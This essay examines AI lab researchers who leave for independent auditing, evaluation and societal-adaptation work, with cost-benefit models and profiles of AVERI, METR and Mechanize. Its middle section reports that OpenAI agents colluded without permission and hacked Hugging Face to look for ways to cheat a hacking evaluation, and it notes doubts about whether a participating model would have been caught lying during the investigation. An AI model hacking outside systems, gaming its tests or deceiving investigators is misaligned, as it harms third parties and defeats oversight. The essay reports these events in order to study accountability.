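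AVERI is a think tank that tries to work out how to make outside audits effective and universal. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* defines such an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. If a lab says it monitors every agent its staff use, testing the model can't confirm that. An auditor would have to read the logs and find out what happens when an alarm goes off. In an April interview for *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed AVERI's case for auditing whole organisations instead of single models. The Hugging Face attack later supported that case, because most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Checking products before release would have missed that model. AVERI's main paper, *Frontier AI Auditing*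 (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), has many co-authors, including Steven Adler, whose warning on leaving OpenAI had drawn little attention.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with Brundage at OpenAI, left soon after he did, having been there nearly three and a half years. In her farewell message she said that some of the past year's changes had unsettled her. After Brundage left and OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team, she could no longer see a place there for her kind of policy research, such as work on tests for dangerous capabilities and on governing AI agents. She had no new job lined up and planned to take a break before looking for gaps in the field. One of her questions was how far evaluations can get as an approach to safety.

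Campbell's message doesn't suggest that this research has to happen outside a lab. She left largely because her collaborators had gone, so she might have stayed at a lab that kept such a team. Other insiders face the same risk. Google is moving its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to global affairs, and Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* describes fears that the team will lose access and independence.

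Bilal Chughtai, who worked on safety and alignment at DeepMind, announced his resignation on 14 September. He wrote that AI could kill everyone, but he was still optimistic that people could steer it safely. According to Wu (2026), in *AI may 'kill us all', says Google DeepMind researcher in exit post*, his LinkedIn profile listed his new employer as BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that trains people in AI safety, so he moved into training rather than evaluation or auditing. If his teaching produces two extra researchers who are each half as useful as he was, safety research loses nothing from his move, and if it produces more, safety research gains.

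Geoffrey Irving, who proposed the limited pause, had left DeepMind for the UK government's AI Security Institute in December 2023. In *Reflections on AISI* he calls it his favourite job so far and says the institute has sharpened discussion of AI risk within the government. He is now leaving for family reasons and plans to start a non-profit for alignment research.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the best public evidence of what an outside body can do. OpenAI's agents had worked together without permission and broken into Hugging Face to look for clues about how to cheat on a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety organisation.

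Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had planned to spend two days at OpenAI for their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, but they went back twice and spent six days there in total. On the first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. For the third, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the agents' main message board. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. People had previously thought that one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

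The three people achieved a lot in six days, but they had much less than METR thinks a full investigation requires. The table compares what they had with the requirements listed in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

| What METR wants for a full investigation | What the three had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Permission to run every model involved and reproduce its behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran about 5% of the agents, but not of the model that ran the rest |
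| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, most of them missing small parts |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
| Ideally, retraining without some of the data to see what changes | Outside the agreed scope |

The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's planned fixes. OpenAI says it now monitors its agents' reasoning and tool use more closely, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), but the three investigators had no mandate to check whether that works. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their write-up. The investigators noted in the text that it had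 removed some details of how the main model was trained, and said it had cut nothing else important to their conclusions.

Another weakness the investigators acknowledged was their reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running the model. They did not catch it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have.

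When the write-up appeared on LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, one reader blamed OpenAI for setting very restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States, and thought the law should require it after serious incidents if companies would not offer it. I think the reader is right about the terms, but without the visit, the public would have had only OpenAI's own report.

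### Access, speech, money and power

Lab employees usually see more of their own company than any outside evaluator does. They can work with a model while it is still in training and hear about problems informally from colleagues. But METR, an outside evaluator, has seen inside several companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let it test internal models and read non-public evidence for its first Frontier Risk Report, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. An employee of one of these labs is very unlikely to see inside the other three. Outside evaluators can also examine one company closely if it lets them. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

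Labs have a legitimate reason to limit this access, since every outsider who holds their secrets is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that a flaw in one researcher's app had let attackers steal a key to METR's account for publicly available models. The attackers could also have read some sensitive model outputs, though METR believes they did not.

Freedom to speak depends less on the employer than one might expect. Hubinger gave his estimate of human extinction while working at Anthropic, so Benton didn't have to leave to give alarming warnings. Now that he has left, he can demand stricter reporting rules for the whole industry without anyone wondering whether he speaks for Anthropic. Evaluators with access to company secrets can share their opinions more freely than their evidence. The companies in the Frontier Risk Report approved which non-public evidence METR could publish,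 and OpenAI controlled what the July investigators could reveal. Someone like Campbell, with no access agreement to protect, can criticise whatever she likes, within any duty of confidentiality to her old employer, but she no longer sees the newest models.

People who leave usually give up their lab shares, and they can lose more than money. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese summary of New York Magazine interviews, mentions the loss of computing power, inside information, colleagues and identity. Kokotajlo recalled a researcher telling him that he was nobody now and asking who would protect him.

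The new employers try to stay financially independent of the labs. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the July investigation, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 over six days. AVERI also accepts free model credits from frontier developers but no cash, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). Its $7.5 million in funding came partly from employees of AI companies, who Brundage told reporters "know where the bodies are buried", according to The Decoder. Those donors may want tougher scrutiny of their employers, but some of their wealth probably depends on their employers' success.

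An evaluator that refuses payment from labs still depends on them for access. A lab that dislikes one report can decline to take part in the next, and an evaluator without access has little to evaluate. Some people who work for evaluators may also hope to work at a lab one day, which gives them a personal reason to stay on good terms with labs.

Neither METR nor AVERI can stop a lab from training or releasing a model. Insiders have somewhat more power, because a company may ask its safety staff to approve a release, but they can lose the argument too. *Why I left Google DeepMind* describes how an employee sent a proposal to the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, while Google was considering a deal with the Pentagon. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who let it languish. Managers insisted that Google wouldn't sign, but it did, without restrictions on killer robots or mass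 AI surveillance, and the employee resigned.

Brundage hopes insurers and large corporate customers will supply some of the missing power by refusing to deal with unaudited labs. A bank can demand an audit without waiting for Congress. But customers will mainly want to know whether the products they buy are safe for them, so the audits they demand may not cover systems that aren't products, such as the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

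### Whether evaluation keeps the labs going

Critics who say safety teams help labs keep scaling can say the same of evaluators. A lab that has let METR evaluate its models can tell politicians and customers that independent experts have examined them, while it keeps scaling. Some critics also argue that METR's best-known chart, which tracks the length of tasks AI can complete, has helped the labs raise money.

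How much harm a certificate does depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose 10 of the next 100 frontier models are dangerous. Without outside tests, nervous managers hold back one model in five, roughly at random, and so stop two of the dangerous ones. Now suppose evaluators detect four of the ten, and the labs treat every other model as certified. If the labs heed every warning, they stop four dangerous models. If they heed half, they stop two, the same as without the tests. If they heed fewer than half, the evaluations have made things worse. Holding models back at random would also stop 18 harmless ones, though someone who wants a slowdown may not mind that.

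Labs don't heed every warning. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6 Astra despite its testers' doubts. Evaluators can reduce the danger by refusing to certify what they haven't checked. The July investigators listed the gaps in their investigation at length, but more people will hear that an independent investigation took place than will read the list.

Benton replies that nobody will agree to slow down because of risks that only the labs can see. Outsiders are even more necessary for enforcement. Amodei has proposed a waiting period before a new model helps to build the next one, but this would be useless if nobody outside the lab could see what its models were doing.

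I find this convincing about enforcement but less so about justification. The Hugging Face attack became public without any evaluator's help, and it probably did more than any test to get executives talking about pacing. But relying on accidents for justification means waiting for one that is serious enough to be noticed but still survivable.

The reply also supports only some kinds of evaluation. A test shortly before release can earn a lab its certificate without showing whether the lab is keeping to a speed limit. Enforcing a limit requires people who can continuously monitor training and internal use, and whom the lab can't remove. Anthropic has promised permanent access, according to The Tribune's *DeepMind AI safety researcher Josh Engels resigns, warns of superintelligence risks*, but this is still a promise by the company under inspection.

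Ruth might be unusually useful in such a job. An evaluator who has to judge whether a lab has stopped a training run needs to know how a lab could disguise one, and few people outside the labs have trained a frontier model. Her move would also slow her lab at least a little.

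## Leaving to work on how society adapts

Some people who leave AI labs evaluate what happens inside them, while others help hospitals, employers, courts and governments prepare for AI. This second group works on adaptation, which means changing institutions, defences, laws and jobs so that an AI capability does less harm once it exists. People may do this work because they think AI is moving too fast, because they have given up on slowing it, or without having any opinion about its speed.

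### Why adaptation may be the scarcer work

Rodriguez points out that if the labs stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, everyone could go on using the current ones, and she thinks these alone could transform science, medicine and the economy. So even a full pause would leave a good deal of upheaval to come.

The economist Jason Furman used to run the White House Council of Economic Advisers, a sort of in-house think tank with about 35 staff. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimates that about ten people using AI could now do most of what the council did then. Many friends and former colleagues disliked the suggestion, and he accepts that he may be wrong. He also treats whether AI could replace the staff as a separate question from whether it should, partly because young economists learn by doing this work. But if his estimate is right, about 25 of those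 jobs depend on a decision by whoever runs the council, and slowing frontier AI development would not protect them.

Institutions have adjusted slowly to this kind of change before. Leicht and Ball, in *Betting on Humans*, recall that wages stagnated and working hours grew in the early decades of the Industrial Revolution, and that things took more than a century to sort themselves out. (Ball is the OpenAI strategist who defended the July letter.)

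Few people are working on how society adapts to AI. In October 2025 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) rejected some economists' view that the effect of AI on jobs was a crowded subject, and described a striking mismatch between the demand for such research and the supply. Funding is also fairly limited. Humanity AI has committed $500 million over five years to AI that puts people first, according to a press release from Human+Tech Week (2026). That is half of what Anthropic is paying one consultancy, Accenture, also over five years. The commitment could also fund many things other than adaptation.

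Scarcity matters to someone choosing a job because it makes them harder to replace. Ruth's lab may be able to replace her at once, but a state employment agency that wants somebody who understands what next year's models will do may have no other candidate. Still, a shortage of people doesn't prove that one more would achieve much. Over 200 economists and AI researchers, including several Nobel laureates, signed a statement called "We Must Act Now", but it names no specific policies, according to The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare*.

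### Economists who left

Tom Cunningham left OpenAI's economic research team in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which relies on people who spoke to WIRED, reports that he wrote in a farewell message to colleagues that the team was torn between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. At least one other team member had left. Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* adds that Cunningham had found it hard to publish good work there, and that OpenAI had become more guarded about research on the economic harm AI might do.

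OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wanted the company to act as a responsible leader, take agency for outcomes and "build the solutions". This is partly right, since a company that causes a problem ought to do more than publish papers about it. But it also gives managers a reason to withhold a bad finding until they can announce a solution with it, when a minister who has to pay for retraining would much rather know early.

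OpenAI has kept publishing on the subject. Its *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), which covers 921 occupations and 148 million American jobs, argues that AI may be able to do much of an occupation's work without eliminating the occupation, because customers may want a human, somebody may have to be accountable, or lower prices may increase demand. This is ordinary, sensible economics, but OpenAI posted it under the heading "Global Affairs", which won't reassure anyone who shares Cunningham's worry.

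In October 2026 New York Magazine interviewed eight people who had worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. At least one thought research on unemployment and social transition is better done outside a company, according to 不懂经. Another interviewee, Pamela Mishkin, who used to lead OpenAI's economic research, said debates about AI safety had long focused on either present problems, such as bias, or the remote prospect of extinction, so people tended to overlook the economic shocks in between. She expects the transition to be hard and painful, and wants to make it gentler. Mishkin also announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, so she evidently sees no conflict between preparing the public and putting pressure on the labs.

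The case for leaving a lab to study AI's effect on jobs seems weaker at Anthropic, which has published grim research about its own product. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model the American economy to 2030. In their modest scenario, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. They thank Cunningham and Zoë Hitzig, both formerly of OpenAI, for comments. But Anthropic's chief executive had already predicted unemployment of 10–20%, according to Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*, so the paper didn't embarrass the company, and publishing a finding that Anthropic disliked would be a better test of its researchers' freedom.

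An economist who leaves also loses access to the company's data. Cunningham co-authored research on how people use ChatGPT, which would have been very hard to do without OpenAI's records. He now works at METR on measuring AI capabilities and modelling recursive self-improvement, according to METR's *Tom Cunningham*. This work is relevant to how much warning everybody gets, though it is quite different from designing unemployment insurance. "We are driving in fog," he said in support of "We Must Act Now".

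Aleksander Madry, who once led OpenAI's preparedness team and later worked on AI reasoning, has left for a venture on AI and the labour market, according to AI Prompt Packs' *Aleksander Madry Leaves OpenAI to Focus on AI's Economic Impact*. His exit may have reduced the lab's capabilities work. An economist's exit would barely affect that work, so economists have to justify leaving by showing that they do better or more honest work elsewhere, rather than by claiming to slow the frontier.

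### Vie McCoy and Coevolution

Vie McCoy, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote on X on 4 December 2026 that the world seemed "on track for permanent human disempowerment" and that work at the company no longer seemed to be helping. *OpenAI Researcher Resigns, Warns Humanity Could Be Ruled by Machines* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reprints the opening of the post. McCoy doesn't consider extinction the most likely outcome and suggests thinking of "p(zoo) rather than p(doom)". In this future, people might be safe and prosperous, like animals in a good zoo, but have no say in how their world is run.

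The Intellectualist compares this with a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and five colleagues. They argue that ordinary people have bargaining power largely because businesses need workers and governments need people to run public institutions. If machines take over those functions, voting and consumer choice may give people less influence. The usual economic forms of adaptation may not restore that power. A government could replace every lost wage with a generous payment and still leave people with no labor to withhold in a strike.

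McCoy plans to work full-time on Coevolution, a project meant to help humans and AI develop together without either dominating. Its first conference runs in San Francisco from 4 to 6 December, with sessions on neurotechnology, understanding AI behaviour, and how different kinds of intelligence might live together. The response to the event persuaded McCoy to leave, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala. McCoy hopes that AI models will one day use signals from the brain to make people wiser and more capable. The project has announced no product, launch date or technical plan.

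This approach addresses the right problem, because people who can do more for themselves have less need of something to look after them, but it is very slow. If brain devices that improve judgement are ten years away and AI that can improve itself is two years away, the devices will arrive eight years too late. McCoy seems to recognise this, and wants the labs to build the most powerful models more slowly so that humans have time to catch up. McCoy also doubts that voluntary slowdowns by companies will be enough. Of the plans in this section, McCoy's depends most on someone else achieving a slowdown.

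### How adaptation works

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi and three colleagues, gives the clearest general account. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. Controlling which systems companies build, and who gets them, becomes harder as more developers can build them, and such controls block good uses along with bad ones. The paper therefore focuses on what happens once people have the capability. Society can avoid a harmful use, defend against it when somebody tries it, or remedy the damage afterwards.

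A criminal gang might use AI agents to lock a hospital's computers and demand a ransom. Arresting such gangs or banning ransom payments makes an attack less likely, and up-to-date software makes it less likely to succeed. If it does succeed, fewer patients suffer if the hospital has back-ups and has practised working on paper. Even if each of these three kinds of defence removes only 30% of the harm that reaches it, together they leave about 34% of the original harm (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

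Helen Toner, who was on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman, argues in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that the first model with a dangerous ability is usually so expensive that only a few companies can build one. Costs then fall quickly, until far more people can get the same ability. Trying to stop this spread for good would require increasingly intrusive controls on chips, software and research. Toner would rather use the time before costs fall, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare defences.

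Vitalik Buterin, who objected that Alexander's Plan C helps everyone to race, made a broader case for defence in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). He argued that some technologies make it easier to attack and others make it easier to protect oneself, and that people should speed up the second kind. Vaccines, cleaner indoor air and secure software are examples. Where defence is easy, people can stay safe without dominating their neighbours or submitting to a powerful protector. Some technologies are hard to classify, though, because a program that finds security holes can help attackers or defenders, depending on who runs it first.

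### Months to spread and months to defend

A slowdown can help society adapt by giving defenders more time. Suppose a capability spreads widely L months after it first appears, and defences take M months to build. If M is larger than L and work on defences starts when the capability appears, people are unprotected for M − L months. If defenders get N months' notice and start work then, that period falls to M − N − L months.

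The table assumes that L is 12 and M is 30. All its figures are illustrative.

| What changes | Notice (N) | Spread (L) | Defence (M) | Unprotected months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 12 | 30 | 18 |
| The whole field slows by 6 months, and defenders wait for the capability to appear | 0 | 12 | 30 | 18 |
| The whole field slows by 6 months, and defenders use the time | 6 | 12 | 30 | 12 |
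| Only the leading lab slows by 6 months, and its rivals carry on | 0 | 6 | 30 | 24 |
| Something delays only the wide spread, by 6 months | 0 | 18 | 30 | 12 |
| Adaptation work makes defences quicker | 0 | 12 | 18 | 6 |
| Quicker defences and 6 months' notice | 6 | 12 | 18 | 0 |

If the whole field slows down and nobody uses the time, the gap starts six months later but lasts just as long. That delay is worth something, but people are no better prepared when the gap comes. Slowing the frontier shortens the gap only if it lengthens L or gives defenders advance warning that they act on. Adaptation shortens M directly.

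In this example, the gap grows if only the leading lab pauses. Its rivals still reach the capability on the same date, but the capability first appears six months later, so defenders start work later. The effect is smaller if rivals depend on copying the leader, and it disappears if the paused lab tells defenders what it expects its next model to do. Someone who mainly fears misuse should therefore ask the lab to share that information as well as to pause.

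A lab can lengthen L by keeping a model's weights secret, protecting them from theft, and giving only vetted users access to the model. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz suggests that some future AI capabilities could have terrifying consequences if American companies with closed models did not have a large lead.

He also reports the best current example of a race between defence and capability. Around the start of December 2026, three US government bodies issued a joint statement on recent advances in codebreaking and hacking. Eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, joined the government in urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Part of the work was already done. NIST, the US standards agency, asked researchers for such methods in 2016, published its first standards in 2024, and planned to retire the old methods by 2035.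 If this work had started only after the recent advances, the eight years spent on standards would still lie ahead.

NIST's schedule has nine years left, so if a way to break the old encryption existed today and spread within a year, some systems would be exposed for another eight. Even a quick switch wouldn't protect encrypted messages that attackers have already stored, because they can read them once they can break the old encryption. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed this in a rule much like the one above, that there is reason to worry if the time data must stay secret, plus the time needed to switch, is longer than the time until somebody can break the encryption.

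L is a poor guide when the first owner of a capability loses control of it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before the capability had spread at all, so a long buffer would not have helped.

### Jobs

Speed matters for jobs too. In Mounk's *David Autor on the Scars That Money Can’t Heal*, the economist David Autor says his research on Chinese competition taught him how scarring rapid change can be when people lose career jobs or a place loses a critical industry.

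There may be plenty of money to compensate people who lose their work to AI. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, labour's share of national income falls from 60% to 45%. The economy would have to grow by a third to bring total labour income back to its earlier level, which would take just over two years at the scenario's growth rate of 15% a year. But even with compensation, a middle-aged accountant would still have lost the work she spent twenty years getting good at.

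Suppose an occupation employs 100,000 people, 5,000 of whom retire or change careers every year, and AI lets employers manage with 20,000 fewer. Employers can make that cut over four years by not hiring, without dismissing anyone, but to make it in one year they have to dismiss 15,000 people. Even the slower change keeps out 20,000 young people who would have entered the occupation. Furman worries about these people, and the Stanford lab's early evidence is consistent with AI harming entry-level workers most.

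Slowing frontier development would slow AI's effect on jobs only if that effect depends on models that don't exist yet. Transformer attributes disputes over job forecasts to disagreements about how capable AI will become and how quickly businesses will adopt it. A pause would slow the growth in capabilities but might speed up adoption. Geoffrey Irving's limited pause would move some capabilities staff to products, and better products built on existing models could replace workers sooner.

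The forecasts are so far apart that it is hard to know how much to prepare. Goldman Sachs expects AI to raise unemployment by about half a percentage point while workers adjust, whereas Amodei warned of 10–20% unemployment. The Decoder found no study showing a significant effect on the labour market as a whole. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, a November 2026 paper from the research group Equitable Growth, argues that this uncertainty is no excuse for failing to help workers now.

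One answer is a law that raises unemployment benefits automatically when unemployment passes a set level. In the modest scenario, it would cost almost nothing. In the extreme one, benefits would rise at once, without waiting for a legislature to recognize the problem, debate it and vote. Most of M in the table would already be over.

### Whether adaptation can help against extinction

People who expect AI to kill everyone may find adaptation beside the point, because back-ups and benefits only help survivors. Nobody would be left to apply remedies, and without them the share of the harm that remains in the hospital example rises from 34% to 49%. The other measures would probably work less well too, since an AI much cleverer than its opponents can look for anything they overlooked.

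But an AI trying to harm people would have to use some particular means, and many of those would be ordinary. Keeping software up to date on more computers would make it harder for the swarm of agents that Amodei fears to take over the internet. Vaccines and clean air work against an engineered disease whether a terrorist or an AI released it. Bernardi and his colleagues include loss of control to AI decision-makers among their examples.

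How much adaptation work helps depends on what the danger comes from. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 20%, and good defences would halve the part that comes through weaknesses people know about. If that part is 10 percentage points, the total falls to 15%. If it is only 2 points, because most of the danger comes from an AI that can defeat any defence people think of, the total falls to 19%. A person who believes the second case is closer to the truth should put most of her effort into slowing AI down or aligning it, though lowering the chance of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would still save many lives in expectation.

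Buterin seems to have accepted much of this. In *d/acc: One Year Later* (2025), he wrote that if superintelligence may be only a few years away, people must slow dangerous technologies as well as speed up good ones. He favored first making those who build, deploy or use AI legally liable for harm. If that proved too weak, he suggested developing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two, to give humanity time to prepare.

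### Whether adaptation helps the labs

Critics say that safety teams and evaluators make it easier for the labs to carry on, and the same complaint applies to work on adaptation. If politicians believe that society can cope with whatever arrives, they have less reason to slow AI progress.

Suppose an adaptation programme shortens the gap by 12 months but reassures politicians enough to lower the chance of a 12-month slowdown from 10% to 5%. Even if defenders would have used every month of that slowdown, the expected loss is 0.6 months, a small fraction of the gain. Someone who wants a slowdown mainly to prevent extinction would get a different result, because she values the lost five percentage points far more.

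The labs' behaviour also counts against the complaint. If honest research on job losses made fast progress look acceptable, OpenAI should have wanted to publish more of it. Instead, Cunningham found publishing difficult. And when Altman wanted to reassure people this year, he said he was "pretty sure" that AI had created more jobs than it had destroyed, rather than citing retraining schemes. The complaint applies much better to researchers who present solutions without first admitting how large the problem is. An adaptation researcher can guard against this by publishing her estimate of M. If she says that defences will take 30 months and the capability will spread in 12, she gives politicians an argument for slowing down.

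The objection that adaptation work increases AI sales is harder to answer. Many programmes for coping with AI largely involve using more of it. Suppose 1,000 hospitals in such a programme each start paying a lab $200,000 a year for AI software that detects network intrusions. The lab earns another $200 million a year, and if it spends a tenth of that on training, it has $20 million more for its next model. Some of those hospitals would have bought the software anyway, so the programme isn't responsible for the whole amount.

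Much adaptation work brings the labs no revenue, including unemployment insurance, vaccines, back-up copies and practice at working without computers. Switching to post-quantum encryption doesn't require AI either, although AI agents will probably do much of the tedious work of finding the old encryption methods in millions of lines of code. When a hospital does need AI, it can often use an older model or one it can run itself. Anyone who has left a lab because of the race has most reason to be wary of projects that measure success by how many organisations adopt AI, because that work is hard to distinguish from selling the labs' products.

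### When slowdown and adaptation compete

Slowing AI and adapting to it mostly need different people and resources. An economist who designs benefits would rarely be much help negotiating a treaty on data centres, and a protester outside Anthropic's headquarters isn't giving up a career in encryption to be there. The two causes compete when they need the same person, the same grant or the same week of a legislator's time.

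Suppose ten specialists need 30 months to build some defence, which is 300 months of work in all. A campaign wants to borrow some of them to win a slowdown that would give six months' notice. If it borrows one, the defence takes 33.3 months, a delay of 3.3 months for a gain of six. If it borrows two, the defence takes 37.5 months, and the 7.5-month delay exceeds the gain. This assumes the campaign is certain to succeed. If it has a one-in-three chance, the expected gain is two months, which is less than the delay from borrowing even one specialist, so it shouldn't borrow anybody.

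A campaign comes out better in this calculation when it recruits people whom the defence doesn't need. Dex Hunter-Torricke spent 15 years in communications for technology companies, most recently at Google DeepMind, and left in late 2025 to work on reining in the industry. He told TIME that he had "only told half the story". Because his background was in communications, his move didn't deprive the defence of someone it needed to write encryption software.

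Ruth is a less obvious case, because she could help either side. Leaving pretraining delays her lab by ten days a year at most. If she then cuts just 1% from the time needed for a 30-month defence, she saves about nine days. She might save far more on a defence against hacking agents, because she has trained such models, but she could offer an unemployment office little beyond an informed guess about what is coming. She could also help both causes by working out how long rivals need to copy a new capability, so that defenders know how much time they have and campaigners how long a slowdown to ask for.

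## People who move towards frontier work, and how peers judge them

Someone who joins a frontier lab, or starts a company to make AI do more work sooner, often has friends who think AI is moving too fast. Those friends tend to say specifically what they had expected of her, so these moves can reveal people's standards more clearly than resignations do.

### Mechanize and the charge of betrayal

In April 2025 Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures and forecasts trends in AI, to start Mechanize, a company that aimed to automate the whole economy. Epoch had received money from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk.

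In *Announcing Mechanize, Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argued that most of AI's value will come from doing ordinary jobs rather than from a few brilliant artificial scientists. Workers earn about $60 trillion a year worldwide, so even 1% of their work is worth $600 billion. The company's founders planned to build simulated workplaces in which AI agents learn a job by trial and error, including how to cope with interruptions and finish long tasks that have no clear measure of success. They thought that automating all work could bring vast abundance, and they wanted this as soon as possible.

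Besiroglu told critics that the resulting growth would make people richer, not poorer. TechCrunch wondered whether the wealth would go to whoever owned the agents, according to Slashdot's *Famed AI Researcher Launches Controversial Startup to Replace All Human Workers Everywhere* (2025). His argument has a serious gap. If AI does all the work, nobody can live on wages, and people who own no shares or land get nothing from growth unless somebody decides to give them some of it.

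People worried about AI risk were angrier about where the founders had come from. Many had taken Epoch for a safety organisation, and now its former staff were using what they had learned there to speed AI up. Defenders replied that Epoch had never been a safety organisation, and that the founders had spent hours on podcasts explaining why they did not accept the usual arguments about AI risk. That is a good answer to the charge that the founders hid their views, but a weaker defence of Epoch, which had sought donors and staff among people worried about AI without making clear that its leaders might not share the worry.

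Another complaint was about money. In early 2023 Epoch was raising funds to last until September 2025. One critic asked what a group owes its donors if its views change while it is still spending their money, and suggested it might have to return the unspent money or pass it on. But the donors had paid for research and received it, and people on both sides of the argument use Epoch's data. Whether Epoch owed a refund depends on what it had told its funders, and most of the people arguing did not know that.

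Oliver Habryka raised a possible conflict of interest. He wondered whether Mechanize would have to pay for Epoch's benchmarks, the standard tests Epoch uses to compare models. If people who know a test's unpublished questions go on to sell training material, models may score better on the test without being better at the work. Epoch also reposted the launch announcement and wished the founders luck, which some readers took as an endorsement.

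Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, answered that his staff held a range of views and that his own were not the organisation's. He had helped start Epoch to learn about AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned. He now favoured faster progress on balance, partly because he "selfishly" wanted his family and friends to benefit. He would not wait 100 years to cut the chance of AI turning out badly from 15% to 1%, since almost everyone he knows would be dead by then. He would seriously consider it if the wait made the risk a hundred times smaller, but he did not think people actually face this choice.

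One critic compared working on AI to holding public office, where people must not favour their own relatives. A defender replied that plenty of people want a slowdown to protect their own children, and nobody calls them selfish. The defender's comparison is fair up to a point, but old and young people have different interests. Suppose that getting powerful AI ten years sooner would cure the diseases of old age but add five percentage points to the chance that AI kills everyone. An 80-year-old man with a 60% chance of dying in those ten years would gain a great deal. A ten-year-old child, with well under a 1% chance of dying in that time, would be much worse off. Someone who hurries AI for older relatives is therefore also choosing for children who would choose differently.

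Finally, critics asked whether Mechanize would bring dangerous AI closer. One of its investors said he feared the labs' pursuit of superhuman researchers much more than economically useful AI. But an environment that teaches an agent to manage a long office project may also help it manage a long research project, and frontier labs are obvious customers for training in both. Still, Mechanize may make little difference, because most start-ups with grand aims fail and others were already trying to automate work.

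Nobody produced good evidence that the founders were acting against their own beliefs. They had argued for years that the risks were overrated, then acted accordingly. They are less hypocritical than a lab researcher who thinks her work may kill everyone, but their consistency doesn't make their work less harmful if the critics are right about AI.

### Joining Anthropic with an exit in mind

Nicholas Carlini, who studies how attackers can make AI models misbehave, left Google DeepMind in March 2025 after seven years because its leadership had made it steadily harder to publish that research. Carlini (2025) explains in *Career Update* that he had published only by forcing his papers through, whatever the rules were. He thinks everyone should share what they know about security flaws because nobody yet knows how to make these systems safe.

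He could have started a security non-profit or looked for a university post, but chose to join Anthropic for a year. He thought he could do the most good in the near term where people train large models, because he might influence a model's design before its release. He also thought he was better at technical work than at advising others. The decision was easy to reverse, since he could leave after two months if the job was terrible. At a non-profit, he would have felt bound to stay for two or three years to avoid wasting donors' money.

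If a new job has a 40% chance of being a mistake, a person who can leave after two months loses 0.8 months on average, while one who has promised to stay two years loses 9.6. The lower figure holds only if she notices the mistake within two months. One of the experts whom 80,000 Hours consulted feared that people at labs make friends, stop worrying and never notice the mistake. Unvested shares also make leaving more expensive than it looked on the first day.

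Carlini protected himself against some of this. Before accepting, he spent more than twenty hours talking to people at Anthropic, from founders to junior researchers. He did not trust the company completely, and advised against ever doing so. He did not expect full artificial general intelligence within two or three years, but said that if it looked possible when his year was up, he should probably rethink everything. If Ruth also set a fixed date for reconsidering, she would at least notice whether the point at which she would leave had shifted.

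Joe Carlsmith had greater doubts. He spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy investigating how dangerous AI might be, then joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the document that describes Claude's intended character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more. He thought that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence and that none should be allowed to impose such a risk on everyone. In his view, the only viable justification for trying to build it was that somebody else otherwise would.

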